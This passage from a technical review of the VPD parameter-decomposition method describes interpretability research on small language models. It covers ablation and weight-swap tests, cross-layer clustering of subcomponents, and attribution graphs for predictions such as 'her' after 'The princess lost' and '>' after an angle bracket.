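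A test on a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters used the same two prompts. Programmers usually abbreviate numpy to "np" and pandas to "pd", and the model has learned both abbreviations. The method found 248 subcomponents. Ablating the ones specific to numpy removed the completion "np" and left predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a divergence below 0.01. Ablating the ones specific to pandas had the same effect on "pd".

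The researchers then swapped the write directions of a subcomponent that responds to numpy and one that responds to pandas. They did this for one pair in an attention value matrix and one pair in an MLP in the same layer, and tried no other pairs. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions for most other tokens hardly changed.

This is better evidence than a successful ablation because decompositions are never trained to withstand such an exchange. Each piece seems to read and write what its directions suggest, even in a model three times as deep as the one that VPD decomposed in full. The paper acknowledges that the task was easy, since each completion is a short memorised sequence. Both edits were in a single layer, so the exchange doesn't test whether the method finds all the parts of a mechanism that spans several layers.

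### Tests on larger models

VPD's developers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in the forum post announcing it, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) narrated. Two months later, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, which Sharkey co-wrote, was more cautious, describing scaling up a full decomposition as costly and risky. It said that the largest language models would need several orders of magnitude more scale, with no known answer to guide the engineering. The four-layer model was then still the largest with a full decomposition.

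*Weights Read and Write Features*, which tested the removal losses, also supplies the main outside test of VPD as a whole. On the same three matrices, its University of Florida team compared VPD with the recast transcoder and with its own method, ASPD. In ASPD, a sparse encoder reads the residual stream and determines which subcomponents are on, and the active ones learn to reproduce the matrix's own output. The intruder-detection scores, where guessing would give 0.2, were:

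| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, any importance above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Recast transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

In the GPT-2 column, VPD again matches a transcoder at the threshold of 0.1, which supports what Bushnaq and colleagues found. In the two larger models, VPD stays close to chance. Its subcomponents in Gemma also respond to many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

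Poor tuning could explain part of this. The team trained on 2 billion tokens and gave the minimality loss the same weight in all three models, a twentieth of its weight in the original VPD run, although this weight is one of the settings that most often needs adjusting. But a version that adjusted the weight automatically did no better. The three matrices also differ in type and depth, as well as in the size of their models. The one in GPT-2 is an MLP matrix in the first layer, while Gemma's is an MLP output matrix and Qwen's is an attention output matrix, both deep in the network.

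The team attributes this to VPD learning only from the model's final output, which is a weak signal for a matrix with many layers after it. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output gives this explanation some support. With that loss and the 0.1 threshold together, VPD's score rose to 0.38 in Gemma and 0.34 in Qwen, though it fell to 0.41 in GPT-2. But a decomposition that has to match a matrix's own output may also count idle mechanisms as needed, because of the noise they add.

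ASPD has also covered more layers than VPD. It decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together into 442,368 subcomponents, with an average of 32 active per matrix on each token. This is not a full decomposition in the sense used so far, because ASPD doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to the weights and never tests whether the inactive ones can be removed in any combination. A subcomponent might therefore belong to a good imitation of the matrix without being part of the matrix itself.

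Edits to the original weights suggest that ASPD's subcomponents do more than imitate the model. Subtracting selected subcomponents confined the effect to a chosen feature 2.7 to 6.7 times as well as subtracting random ones, depending on the model. For VPD the ratio was 0.5 to 0.9. Each edit changed only one matrix, so the edits don't test whether removing subcomponents from several layers together would have an equally confined effect.

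## Grouping pieces from different layers into one mechanism

Each subcomponent that SPD and VPD return is part of a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers is split into several subcomponents. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposed combining subcomponents that tend to be active together, but gave no procedure for doing so. Its toy networks didn't require one because the researchers already knew which subcomponents belonged together, but the paper acknowledged that other networks would require an explicit algorithm.

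Two algorithms have followed, one published by Bushnaq and colleagues with VPD and the other proposed in *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, presented at ICLR 2026. Both rely on *co-activation*, meaning that the network needs two subcomponents at the same time.

### Grouping by description length

VPD's clustering begins with a record of which subcomponents the model needs at each token of a batch of text. It rounds every importance above 0.01 up to 1 and the rest down to 0. A group of subcomponents counts as active at a token if at least one of its members is. With $k$ groups, the cost of a grouping is

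$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is active and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it, which serves as its total rank.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the two terms by imagining two kinds of reader. The first already has the full list of components and needs only the index of each active one, which takes $\log_2 k$ bits. The second sees a single token's computation without the list, so they need the matrices themselves, which take longer to describe as their rank grows. The value of $\alpha$ sets how much weight the second kind of reader gets.

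This is a better reason for penalising rank than the one in the APD paper, which the paper admitted it could not fully defend. But it fits the formula only roughly, because the formula counts each subcomponent as one, even though an MLP subcomponent in the four-layer model contains 2.5 times as many numbers as an attention subcomponent.

Suppose that there are 1,024 groups, so an index takes 10 bits. Two of the groups are single subcomponents in different layers. Each is active on 100 tokens, and on 90 of those tokens both are. Kept apart, they cost

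$$2 \times 100 \times (10 + \alpha) = 2000 + 200\alpha.$$

The merged group has rank two and is active on 110 tokens, 90 that need both pieces and 20 that need only one. It costs about

$$110 \times (10 + 2\alpha) = 1100 + 220\alpha.$$

Merging saves 900 bits but adds $20\alpha$, so it reduces the total if $\alpha$ is below 45. If the two pieces were both active on only 50 tokens, the merged group would be active on 150 tokens and need $1500 + 300\alpha$ bits, and merging would reduce the total only if $\alpha$ were below 5.

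For two subcomponents that are active equally often, the general condition is

$$\alpha < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network needs one of them on a token where it needs the other. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using this condition to choose $\alpha$. For the 9,972 live subcomponents of their language model, each starting as its own group, it gives:

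| α | Overlap above which two subcomponents merge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 60 | 90% |

The choice of $\alpha$ therefore determines whether two pieces with a 60% overlap count as one mechanism or two. The data can't show which value is right, because $\alpha$ expresses a preference between kinds of description. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not search very carefully for the best value. They seldom used the groups in their analyses, because most subcomponents were easy to interpret individually.

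### What the cost formula favours

Large groups are harder to extend than small ones. Suppose a group of ten subcomponents and a single subcomponent are each active on 100 tokens and share 90 of them, as in the previous example. The limit on $\alpha$ falls from 45 to about 8, because merging them counts ten unneeded subcomponents as active on every token that needs only the single one. A mechanism with many parts in many layers will therefore stay in one group only if its parts are almost always active on the same tokens.

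The formula also separates specialised steps from general ones. Suppose an early piece is active on 1,000 tokens, including all 100 tokens on which a later piece is active. Even if the later piece depends entirely on the earlier one, merging them is worthwhile only if $\alpha$ is below about 1.1. Since each subcomponent belongs to exactly one group, an early step used by ten later computations can be grouped with at most one of them. The groups therefore describe mechanisms that share no parts, which may be uncommon in a network that reuses its early layers.

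Rare subcomponents have the opposite problem. Every merger reduces the number of groups, which slightly shortens the index of every other group. The example above leaves out this saving. In the four-layer model, about 205 subcomponents are active per token, so the first merger saves about 0.03 bits per token, or 300 bits over 10,000 tokens. Merging two subcomponents that are each active on one token in 10,000, and never on the same one, wastes only $2\alpha$ bits over the same text. The formula therefore favours merging them for any $\alpha$ below about 150. The merger shortens the description, but it is no evidence that the two subcomponents are related. Before treating a group of rare subcomponents as a mechanism, one should check that its members are active on the same tokens.

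### Randomised merging

Thousands of subcomponents can be grouped in too many ways to compare them all, so the algorithm builds groups step by step. At the start, each of the 9,972 live subcomponents is its own group, which gives about 50 million possible pairs. The algorithm ranks the pairs by how much merging them would change the cost.

Always merging the best pair could lead to a poor grouping, since mergers are never undone. The algorithm therefore picks a pair at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-0.2J}$, where $J$ is the pair's position in the ranking, counting from zero. It has an 18% chance of picking the best pair and a 63% chance of picking one of the best five.

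The algorithm merges groups until only one is left. It then returns the groups that existed when further mergers stopped lowering the objective. Because its choices are random, two runs on the same decomposition can return different groups.

### Grouping by correlation

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* starts from the Pearson correlation between the importances of two subcomponents. The correlation is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, the two pieces from the earlier example have a correlation of 0.90 if they share 90 tokens and 0.49 if they share 50.

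Correlation accounts for how often two pieces would coincide by chance, which the description-length cost does not. Suppose two unrelated pieces are each active on 90% of tokens. They will both be active on about 81% of tokens, and their correlation will be zero. Since each is active on 90% of the tokens where the other is, the description-length method treats them like the pair that shared 90 tokens out of 100, and would merge them at the same values of $\alpha$. However, a piece whose importance never varies across tokens has no correlation with anything. The output matrices of the toy MLP networks consist of pieces like this, so correlation could not join them across layers.

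The correlations define a graph that links similar subcomponents, including those in different layers. The method then applies *spectral clustering*, a standard technique that uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph to place strongly connected points close together. Two subcomponents can end up in the same cluster because both correlate with several others, even if they correlate only modestly with each other. This could help with mechanisms that have many steps, but it could also merge separate mechanisms that share a subcomponent.

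The method recovered the correct groups in synthetic models with known circuits. In small language models, it found clusters that span several layers and seem to have consistent roles, such as tracking the important people or things in a text, or handling verb tense. The evidence for these roles is the text on which each cluster is most active, which shows when the model uses the pieces but not what they do. The paper therefore offers the clusters as hypotheses for later causal tests.

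### A component for opening angle brackets

The clearest cross-layer group that Bushnaq and colleagues describe consists of three subcomponents in attention value matrices, which help determine what information a head copies from a token. One is in the second layer and two are in the third (layers 1 and 2 in the paper, which counts from zero). All three are important mainly at opening angle brackets, including those inside longer tokens such as "></" and "}<".

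The group was found in a study of how the model closes a bracket. Another group in the same study has four subcomponents, two of them in the third layer's value matrix, and responds more broadly, to opening angle brackets, curly brackets, quotation marks and the beginnings of links.

Pieces in two layers therefore seem devoted to passing on the fact that an angle bracket has opened. But the third-layer pieces could get this fact from the token itself or from something the second-layer piece wrote to the stream, and the activity would look the same either way. Bushnaq and colleagues ablated individual subcomponents and the attention outputs of whole layers in the bracket-closing circuit, but not these three pieces as a unit. The evidence for treating them as one component is their shared activity and common theme.

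### Recovering groups that are already known

Mayner tested co-activation against other ways of deciding which subcomponents belong together. The main alternative was a Fisher measure, which compares subcomponents by how small changes to them would affect the output. A related measure, K-FAC, also accounts for the activations that a subcomponent takes as input. Mayner had predicted beforehand that the Fisher measure would do better than co-activation.

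The first test used 20 published decompositions of toy MLP networks with one, two or three layers, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD. Pieces in different layers counted as one mechanism if they served the same input. A second test used 27 decompositions in which the correct groups were planted in advance. The score below is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping:

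| Measure | Toy MLP networks | Planted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation, without rounding | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fisher | −0.01 | 0.36 |

Grouping by co-activation was almost perfect on the toy MLP networks, including those with three layers. However, these networks make grouping easy, since each function has its own, rarely active input. The test also supplied the correct number of groups, and it defined a mechanism as the pieces that serve one input, which is close to defining mechanisms by co-activation.

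On the planted groups, co-activation did no better than chance. Its scores didn't even separate pairs in the same group from other pairs, so the learned importances evidently contained no usable information about the grouping. Mayner attributes this to how that benchmark was built and doesn't take it as general support for the Fisher measure. In another constructed test, where separate mechanisms had independent triggers but the same effect on the output, co-activation did much better than Fisher. The two measures fail in different cases, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than either one alone.

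The threshold used to round importances also matters. On the toy MLP networks, co-activation scored 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1, but 0.76 with 0.01, the default in VPD's clustering. The 0.76 is uncertain, since the interval for how far it falls below the score with unrounded importances runs from zero to 0.68. A threshold of 0.01 counts an importance of 0.02 as full participation, so weak and possibly meaningless activations can hide the real pattern.

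### Why pieces can be active together

Clustering rests on the idea that parts of the weights that many inputs use together "may be part of the same mechanism", as Bushnaq and colleagues put it. But the parts may instead be used together because they have a common cause. For example, an opening quotation mark might trigger one part in the second layer that helps the model close the quotation later, and another in the third layer that makes informal words more likely. The network would need both after every opening quotation mark, even if neither used the other's output.

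By the description-length standard, merging the two pieces is correct, because any description of what the model did after a quotation mark has to include both. The speedometer and the steering wheel ended up in one component for the same reason. But removing the group to stop the model from closing quotations would also change its choice of words. Using text with many formal quotations might separate the two pieces.

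When two pieces of a mechanism cancel each other, as in the earlier example, VPD marks both as needed even on tokens where the mechanism as a whole has no effect. Clustering happens after training and uses the importances VPD assigned, so the merged group counts as active on those tokens too.

Bushnaq and colleagues call their rule for when a group is active somewhat conservative. If the members can be removed in any combination, the whole group can be removed too, but a group that can be removed whole may have members that cannot be removed separately. For two pieces, testing every combination means varying two masks separately, while testing the group means varying one shared mask. The rule can therefore count a group as active too often. Measuring each group's importance again after clustering would correct this, and might show that some groups matter less often than their members do.

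Backup mechanisms can cause the opposite error. If the decomposition misses a piece, as it did in the toy model with redundant attention, that piece has no importances to compare, so no clustering method can add it to its group.

### Steps that happen at different tokens

VPD's clustering counts two subcomponents as active together only if the network needs them at the same token. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot detect circuits whose steps occur at different positions. They give the example of an induction circuit, in which the query and key pieces might never be active at the same token.

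In the toy induction circuit described earlier, where the model finds the first S and predicts the token after it, "r", the pieces fall at three places:

| Place | Pieces needed there |
|---|---|
| First S | Layer 1 key, layer 1 value |
| "r" | Layer 1 query, layer 2 key, layer 2 value |
| Final S | Layer 2 query |

Grouping by same-token counts would split this single circuit into at least three groups. The middle group would correctly join pieces from both layers, but it would leave out the piece that supplies the information about S and the piece that starts the final search. The first-layer key might also end up in a group of its own, because it was important at many other tokens.

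Counting co-activation over whole sequences instead would group too many subcomponents together. A subcomponent that is active on 1% of tokens, independently from token to token, will appear at least once in 99.4% of 512-token texts, so almost any two such subcomponents would seem to belong together. Counting co-activation across pairs of tokens that attention connects would be more selective, and could match a key piece at one token with a query piece at another. But this would require a rule for how much attention counts as a connection, and attention can be strong even where the information it carries has no effect.

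The limitation is serious for language models because attention is their only way of moving information between tokens. Same-token clustering tends to split computations that collect information at one token and use it at another, and these computations are likely to involve several layers.

### Checking whether one piece reads what another writes

*Weights Read and Write Features* uses a stricter condition for linking two pieces. It multiplies a measure of their joint activity by the overlap between the direction that the earlier piece writes and the direction that the later one reads:

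$$\text{score}(1,2) = \mathbb{E}\big[g_2\, g_1\,(V_1^\top x)\big]\;\langle U_1, V_2\rangle.$$

The average is over tokens, and $x$ is the input to the earlier piece's matrix. Suppose both pieces are active on the same 1% of tokens, where the earlier one contributes 3 along its write direction. If the two directions have unit length and overlap by 0.5, the score is 0.01 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.015. If they are perpendicular, the score is zero, however often the pieces are active together. The condition would therefore reject the two quotation-mark pieces if the later one didn't read what the earlier one wrote.

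The paper used such scores to link pieces of a known circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A piece that detects a repeated name and another that takes part in induction both turned out to feed a piece in a later layer that steers attention away from the repeated name. The researchers checked selected links by intervening on the weights and by other methods, so some links have causal support beyond the score.

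The score doesn't account for what intermediate layers do to the signal. The average can also be zero if the earlier piece contributes positive amounts on some tokens and equally large negative amounts on others, even though the later piece reads both. Query and key pieces need a separate formula for each head, because neither reads what the other writes.

The score would also miss layers that work in parallel. If two layers each read the same input and add half of a function to the output, neither reads what the other writes, so the score is zero. Co-activation would group them. The two halves count as a single mechanism if "mechanism" means parts that compute one function, which is the meaning the description-length principle supports. They don't if it means parts that pass information to each other, which is what this score measures.

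### Causal tests of whole groups

Sparse autoencoder features can also be grouped by co-activation, and researchers have intervened directly on the resulting groups. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* formed groups for countries and for relations between a country and something else. Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one produced answers that fitted a different country or relation. Amplifying a country group and a relation group together changed both parts of the answer. These interventions act on activations, so they don't identify the weights responsible, but claims about groups of weights need the same kind of evidence.

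For parameter decomposition, the closest ablation erased the completion "np" in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. The researchers chose which subcomponents to remove by comparing how ablating each one affected two prompts, not by clustering, so the result doesn't test a method for finding cross-layer groups.

Mayner tested 1,024 clusters from the four-layer language model. When the model kept only some of its clusters, over a range of sizes, its predictions changed less with co-activation clusters than with gradient-based clusters. Mayner then chose the clusters most relevant to particular predictions and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell without them, and how much of its performance the model recovered with only them.

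For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the expected next word was "her". Removing the chosen co-activation clusters lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats (natural-log units), and switching on only those clusters closed 99.9% of the gap between a model with everything off and one with everything on. For the K-FAC clusters, the figures were 1.8 nats and 0.1%. The co-activation clusters also had much larger effects than the K-FAC clusters across 60 prompts about closing brackets and similar marks, and 16 about possessive pronouns.

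This is good evidence that co-activation is a better basis for grouping than the gradient measures Mayner tried, but weaker evidence that each group is a mechanism. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give "her" a log-probability of −10.8, so the fall of 14.2 nats made the word less likely than under random guessing. A model that had lost only its knowledge of the businesswoman's gender should still give "her" a fairly high probability.

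The clusters probably included parts that the model needs more generally. Removing them also disturbed unrelated text more than removing the gradient-based clusters did. In the bracket tests, the difference was about 6 nats of KL divergence compared with one of the gradient measures. A large enough set of pieces would score well on both of Mayner's main measurements even if the group boundaries were arbitrary. A comparison with random groups would have helped to rule this out, but the random groups in the compression test did not cover the range of sizes that Mayner compared.

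Mayner also planned to measure interactions between pieces, a more direct test of whether the members of a group work together. Each comparison required 256 matched pairs of subcomponents, but the co-activation clusters provided none, so the test gave no result. No published test appears to apply VPD's adversarial search to whole groups, with all members of a group sharing one mask.

A simple test for interaction is to remove two pieces separately and then together. In the earlier two-layer example, this would show that the second layer responds to the first, because the separate drops in output add up to more than the joint drop. Language models are harder to test this way because the result depends on the scale used to measure the output. If two unrelated pieces each halve the probability of a token, removing either one lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. The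 separate drops in probability add up to 0.8 and the joint drop is 0.6, which looks like an interaction. On a logarithmic scale, the separate drops add up to exactly the joint drop, so no interaction appears.

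## Following one prediction through the layers

Bushnaq and colleagues built *attribution graphs* for their four-layer language model to trace which subcomponents influenced one prediction on one prompt, and through which others. Clustering instead looks for subcomponents that the model needs together across many texts. Each node in an attribution graph is a subcomponent, and each link has a number that estimates how strongly one subcomponent affects another. Links can run from an earlier token to a later one, so they can join steps that same-token clustering keeps apart.

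Ameisen and colleagues had drawn similar graphs with transcoder latents as the nodes. Using subcomponents instead allows the graph to also include the query and key matrices that determine where attention goes.

### Measuring direct influence

The activation $a_i$ of subcomponent $i$ is again the number $V_i^\top x$ that it reads from its input. The attribution from a source $i$ to a target $j$ is

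$$\text{attr}(i \to j) = g_i\, a_i \left(\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}\right)^{*}.$$

The derivative measures how much the target's activation changes when the source's activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the source's activation estimates how much the source contributes to the target. The causal importance $g_i$ then removes sources that the model doesn't need at that token, even if their activations are large.

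The star means the calculation stops gradients from flowing through any subcomponent other than the source. Suppose a source has an activation of 2, and the target receives half of this directly. A third subcomponent receives three times the source's activation and passes a fifth of the result to the target. An ordinary derivative includes both routes, so it equals 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1, giving an attribution of 2.2. With stopped gradients, the derivative is 0.5 and the attribution is 1.0. The indirect route appears as two separate links, 6 into the third subcomponent and 1.2 out of it (if its importance is 1). Without the stop, the graph would count that 1.2 twice.

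A direct effect can also skip layers, because a subcomponent in the fourth layer can read what the first layer wrote to the residual stream. A graph that linked only neighbouring layers would leave out these effects.

### Keeping what one prediction needs

Even a simple prompt activates hundreds of subcomponents, because VPD's importance function tries to preserve the model's predictions at every token. To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the weights and subcomponents and train new importances for that prompt alone. If the model predicts token $y$ at position $t$, the loss is

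$$-\log p_{\text{masked}}(y \mid x, t) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{t',\,l,\,c} |\tilde g_{t',c}^{\,l}|^{p},$$

up to constant factors, where $\tilde g$ are the new importances and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalises them. Training starts from the original importances. Only subcomponents that were important on the prompt to begin with can stay in the graph.

They prune in two ways. One uses random and adversarial masks, as VPD's own training does, so the prediction must hold even when the masks restore any part of the dropped subcomponents. The other uses the new importances directly as masks, so it tests the prediction only with the dropped subcomponents absent.

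VPD usually keeps the adversary from exploiting noise by making it share its masks across many texts. This isn't possible with a single prompt, so the adversary controls only the subcomponents that were important on the original prompt, and the others get random masks.

### The princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. After adversarial pruning, the graph for this prediction has 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues worked back from the output, following the two largest positive attributions.

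The largest comes from an attention output subcomponent in the fourth layer. Removing it from the intact model changes the top prediction to "his". This subcomponent's strongest incoming links are from a key subcomponent and a value subcomponent at the token "princess". The key subcomponent is important on almost every token, so the head seems to be attending to the previous token, as it usually does. The value subcomponent supplies the information about gender, which it gets mainly from the first layer's MLP, so this pathway connects the first layer directly to the fourth.

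The first-layer piece is hard to label because it is active on women's names and text about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. The pathway fits the idea that the model carries femaleness forward from "princess", but not every piece of it is specific to gender.

The other pathway detects the verb. Subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "lost" and feed a pair of subcomponents in the third layer's MLP, which raises the probability of pronouns. The importance of the first subcomponent in this pair depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is 1 at "do" and at the first "like", which is a verb, but 0 at the second "like", which isn't.

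The same analysis of "The prince lost" gave a graph of 160 subcomponents for the prediction "his". Of these, 95 also appear in the princess graph at the same token positions, including those in the verb pathway. The subcomponents that carry femaleness are missing from the prince graph, as one would expect.

### Small circuits that fail under adversarial masks

Pruning the princess graph without random or adversarial masks leaves just six subcomponents. They match the main pieces of the two pathways almost exactly, and by themselves they raise the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But the prediction collapses if an adversary can choose how much of the dropped material to restore:

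| Prediction and pruning method | Subcomponents | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", with adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "her", importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his", with adversary | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Bushnaq and colleagues pruned one graph with random masks alone. It had 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005, so random masks weren't enough to expose the missing parts.

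The small graph probably fails because other pathways favour different words and the model has to suppress them. Suppose that before the final softmax, "her" has a score of 4 and "the" has a score of 0. The score of "the" is 0 only because one pathway adds 10 to it and another subtracts 10. If these are the only two candidates, "her" has a probability of 98%. Removing both pathways leaves that probability unchanged, so pruning can drop them even though the model relies on the second to cancel the first. If only the second were removed, the probability of "her" would fall to 0.25%.

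The six pieces are therefore enough to produce "her", but they don't explain why the model produces it with everything else present. Nor does the higher probability they give "her" make them a better explanation. The intact model gives 41% of its probability to other tokens, and removing whatever supports those tokens lowers the pruning loss. The larger graphs have the same problem, since their probabilities reach 1.000 when the importances serve as masks. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a loss that would avoid this by matching the model's full distribution, but they didn't use it for these graphs.

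The two princess graphs differ in size partly because their settings differed. The penalty $\lambda$ was 1.0 for the small graph and 0.09 for the large one, so it favored dropping pieces much more strongly in the small graph. The adversary may also exploit noise peculiar to this prompt, despite the restriction on what it can control. Neither point makes the six-piece account adequate, but the ratio of 150 to 6 doesn't cleanly measure how adversarial masks affect graph size.

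For "his", pruning without random or adversarial masks again left six subcomponents. The ones that carry gender respond to both male and female contexts, but more often to male ones. With only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his" on the princess prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that the model predicts male pronouns by default unless something contradicts them. The six-subcomponent graph is weak evidence, but the earlier ablation also supports this idea, because removing one subcomponent from the otherwise intact model changed "her" to "his".

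### The same problem in other pruning work

Small circuits found without parameter decomposition have also proved misleading. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* tests a pruning method that Gao and colleagues published in 2025 for models trained to have few nonzero weights. It uses a nonsense task in which the right answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

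In another circuit from the post, a head that normally attends to a person's name attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only value nodes that respond to names. This shortcut replaced the part of the model's computation that locates the name.

A third test measured how well the pruned circuits generalise. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The author pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. In those sentences, choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model was right on 81% of those sentences.

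One of APD's developers commented that pruning graphs from parameter decomposition had produced similar results, and suggested that the cancellation described above was the cause. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can remove a set whose effects cancel as required. The post identifies a final normalisation step as another cause. Removing most of a network makes its activations smaller, and this step scales them back up, which exaggerates the effect of the few pieces left. Holding the scale fixed gave larger circuits, but they didn't always generalise better.

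These experiments show that pruning can produce a plausible but false circuit even when the model's weights and the nodes are fixed. Because they used whole nodes in specially trained models, they can't show how often VPD's graphs are wrong.

### Closing an angle bracket

The second case study asks why the model predicts ">" after "< u , v", which it does with a probability of 0.547. The adversarially pruned graph has 158 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues removed several of them from the intact model:

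| Removed from the model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One fourth-layer MLP piece | 0.158 |
| One third-layer MLP piece | 0.243 |
| Both of these MLP pieces | 0.046 |
| Second-layer attention outputs at "v" | 0.015 |
| Third-layer attention outputs at "v" | 0.02 |
| Fourth-layer attention outputs at "v", except one | 0.498 |

The attention rows cover only the output subcomponents in the graph. Without the two MLP pieces, the model shifts probability to other closing marks, so it still seems to represent that something is open. Removing the third layer's attention outputs has a similar effect. The probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075, so this attention layer appears to supply the type of bracket.

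The fourth layer shows why a large ablation effect can be hard to interpret. Its remaining output subcomponent works like a constant that keeps activations at their usual size, so removing it ruins the prediction for reasons unrelated to brackets. The third layer also has such a subcomponent, but removing all the other output subcomponents in that layer brings the probability below 0.001 under adversarial masks, so the constant doesn't explain the layer's importance.

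The attributions suggest that the second and third layers work partly in series. The second layer moves information from "<" to "v", partly through ordinary attention to recent tokens and partly through attention to formatting boundaries. This information helps activate a query for opening marks in the third layer. The query matches "<", and the third layer copies more information about "<" to "v".

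Clustering missed the link in series. The shared component for opening angle brackets contains value pieces in both layers, all active at "<". The link runs through a query at "v", a different token, so the clustering algorithm could not include it.

The evidence for this link is less direct than the evidence that both layers matter. The ablations show that the prediction depends on the second layer's outputs, but these could also affect later MLPs directly. Testing the link would require blocking only their effect on the third-layer query and checking whether attention to "<" weakens. The strongest signal into one of the two query pieces comes from a subcomponent that is active throughout markup and code, while a piece that tracks unclosed angle brackets contributes only a little. The query may respond more to the kind of text than to the open bracket.

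Ablations suggest that the two MLP pieces contribute almost independently. Removing them separately lowers the log-odds of ">" against all other tokens combined by 1.9 and 1.3, and removing both lowers it by 3.2. The attributions in the graph suggest that these pieces too work partly in series, because the third-layer piece feeds the fourth-layer one. The ablations give no sign of such a link, though it could still exist if some backup offset its effect.

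### Fourteen subcomponents for a bracket

Pruning without random or adversarial masks reduces the bracket graph to 14 subcomponents. The graph's main route runs from "<", partly through the first layer's MLP, to the third layer's attention, and then through the MLPs of the third and fourth layers. The pruned graph predicts ">" correctly when the importances serve as masks, but fails completely under adversarial masks.

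The settings matter less here than in the princess example. The penalty was 0.1 for the graph with 14 subcomponents and 0.05 for the one with 158, but an adversarially pruned graph for the related prediction of ">" after "u" still had 162 subcomponents with a penalty of 0.1. The difference in size therefore comes mostly from the masks.

A further test shows how misleading the simpler masks can be. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention outputs from the 158-piece graph. With the importances as masks, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000, which would suggest that the second layer's attention is unnecessary. Under adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 they got by removing the same pieces from the intact model. This is good evidence for adversarial masks because ablating the intact model involves no adversary.

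### What an attribution leaves out

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes an attribution graph as "a rough approximation of how strongly the subcomponents interact". Each link is a local estimate, so the link between two subcomponents can be strong on one prompt and weak on another.

Saturated attention makes the estimate less accurate, as it does for APD. The graph can then show a weak link from the piece that determines where the head attends. Pruning reduces this risk because it chooses nodes by ablation, so the piece should stay in the graph even if its links look unimportant.

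The number on a link also doesn't describe the function the target computes. Suppose two sources $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. Each attribution is 1 whether the target computes $a + b$ or ReLU($a + b - 1$), but only the first target still responds when one source is missing. Nobody could tell from the links alone which function the network uses, or work out the model's output on a new prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish attribution graphs from computational graphs, which would specify how each node depends on the ones before it.

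The missing functions could be simple. Unrelated circuits in an MLP would disrupt each other if they interacted strongly at the same neurons, so training should discourage such interactions. As a rough test, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much pairs of subcomponents connect to the same neurons and how often both are strongly active at the same token. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below the value for a subcomponent paired with itself. Many of the exceptions were pairs from the same cluster or pairs that included one of a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others.

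VPD found unusually few live subcomponents in the second layer. That layer also had many more interactions, which the researchers think may be another sign that its decomposition is partly faulty. The measure of interactions is crude in any case, because it doesn't show whether an interaction changes the model's output.

The larger graphs aren't complete explanations either. Adversarial masks still lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443, so some relevant computation lies outside the 150 subcomponents. The researchers interpreted two main pathways in the graph and left most of the other nodes unexplained. The bracket study describes many more pieces individually, but its researchers couldn't find a clear role for one of the second layer's five attention outputs.

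### One prompt and many prompts

A graph for one prompt shows only what the model used on that prompt. A mechanism, in the sense used so far, should do the same job with the same weights wherever the model needs it. The prince and princess graphs are some evidence of this because both contain the verb pathway, but they come from nearly identical sentences. The six-piece graph also transferred to "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895 when its importances served as masks, which fell to 0.275 under random masks.

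To find links that recur, Bushnaq and colleagues also define an attribution over a whole dataset:

$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{\sum \text{attr}(i \to j)}{\text{RMS}(a_j)\,\sum g_i}.$$

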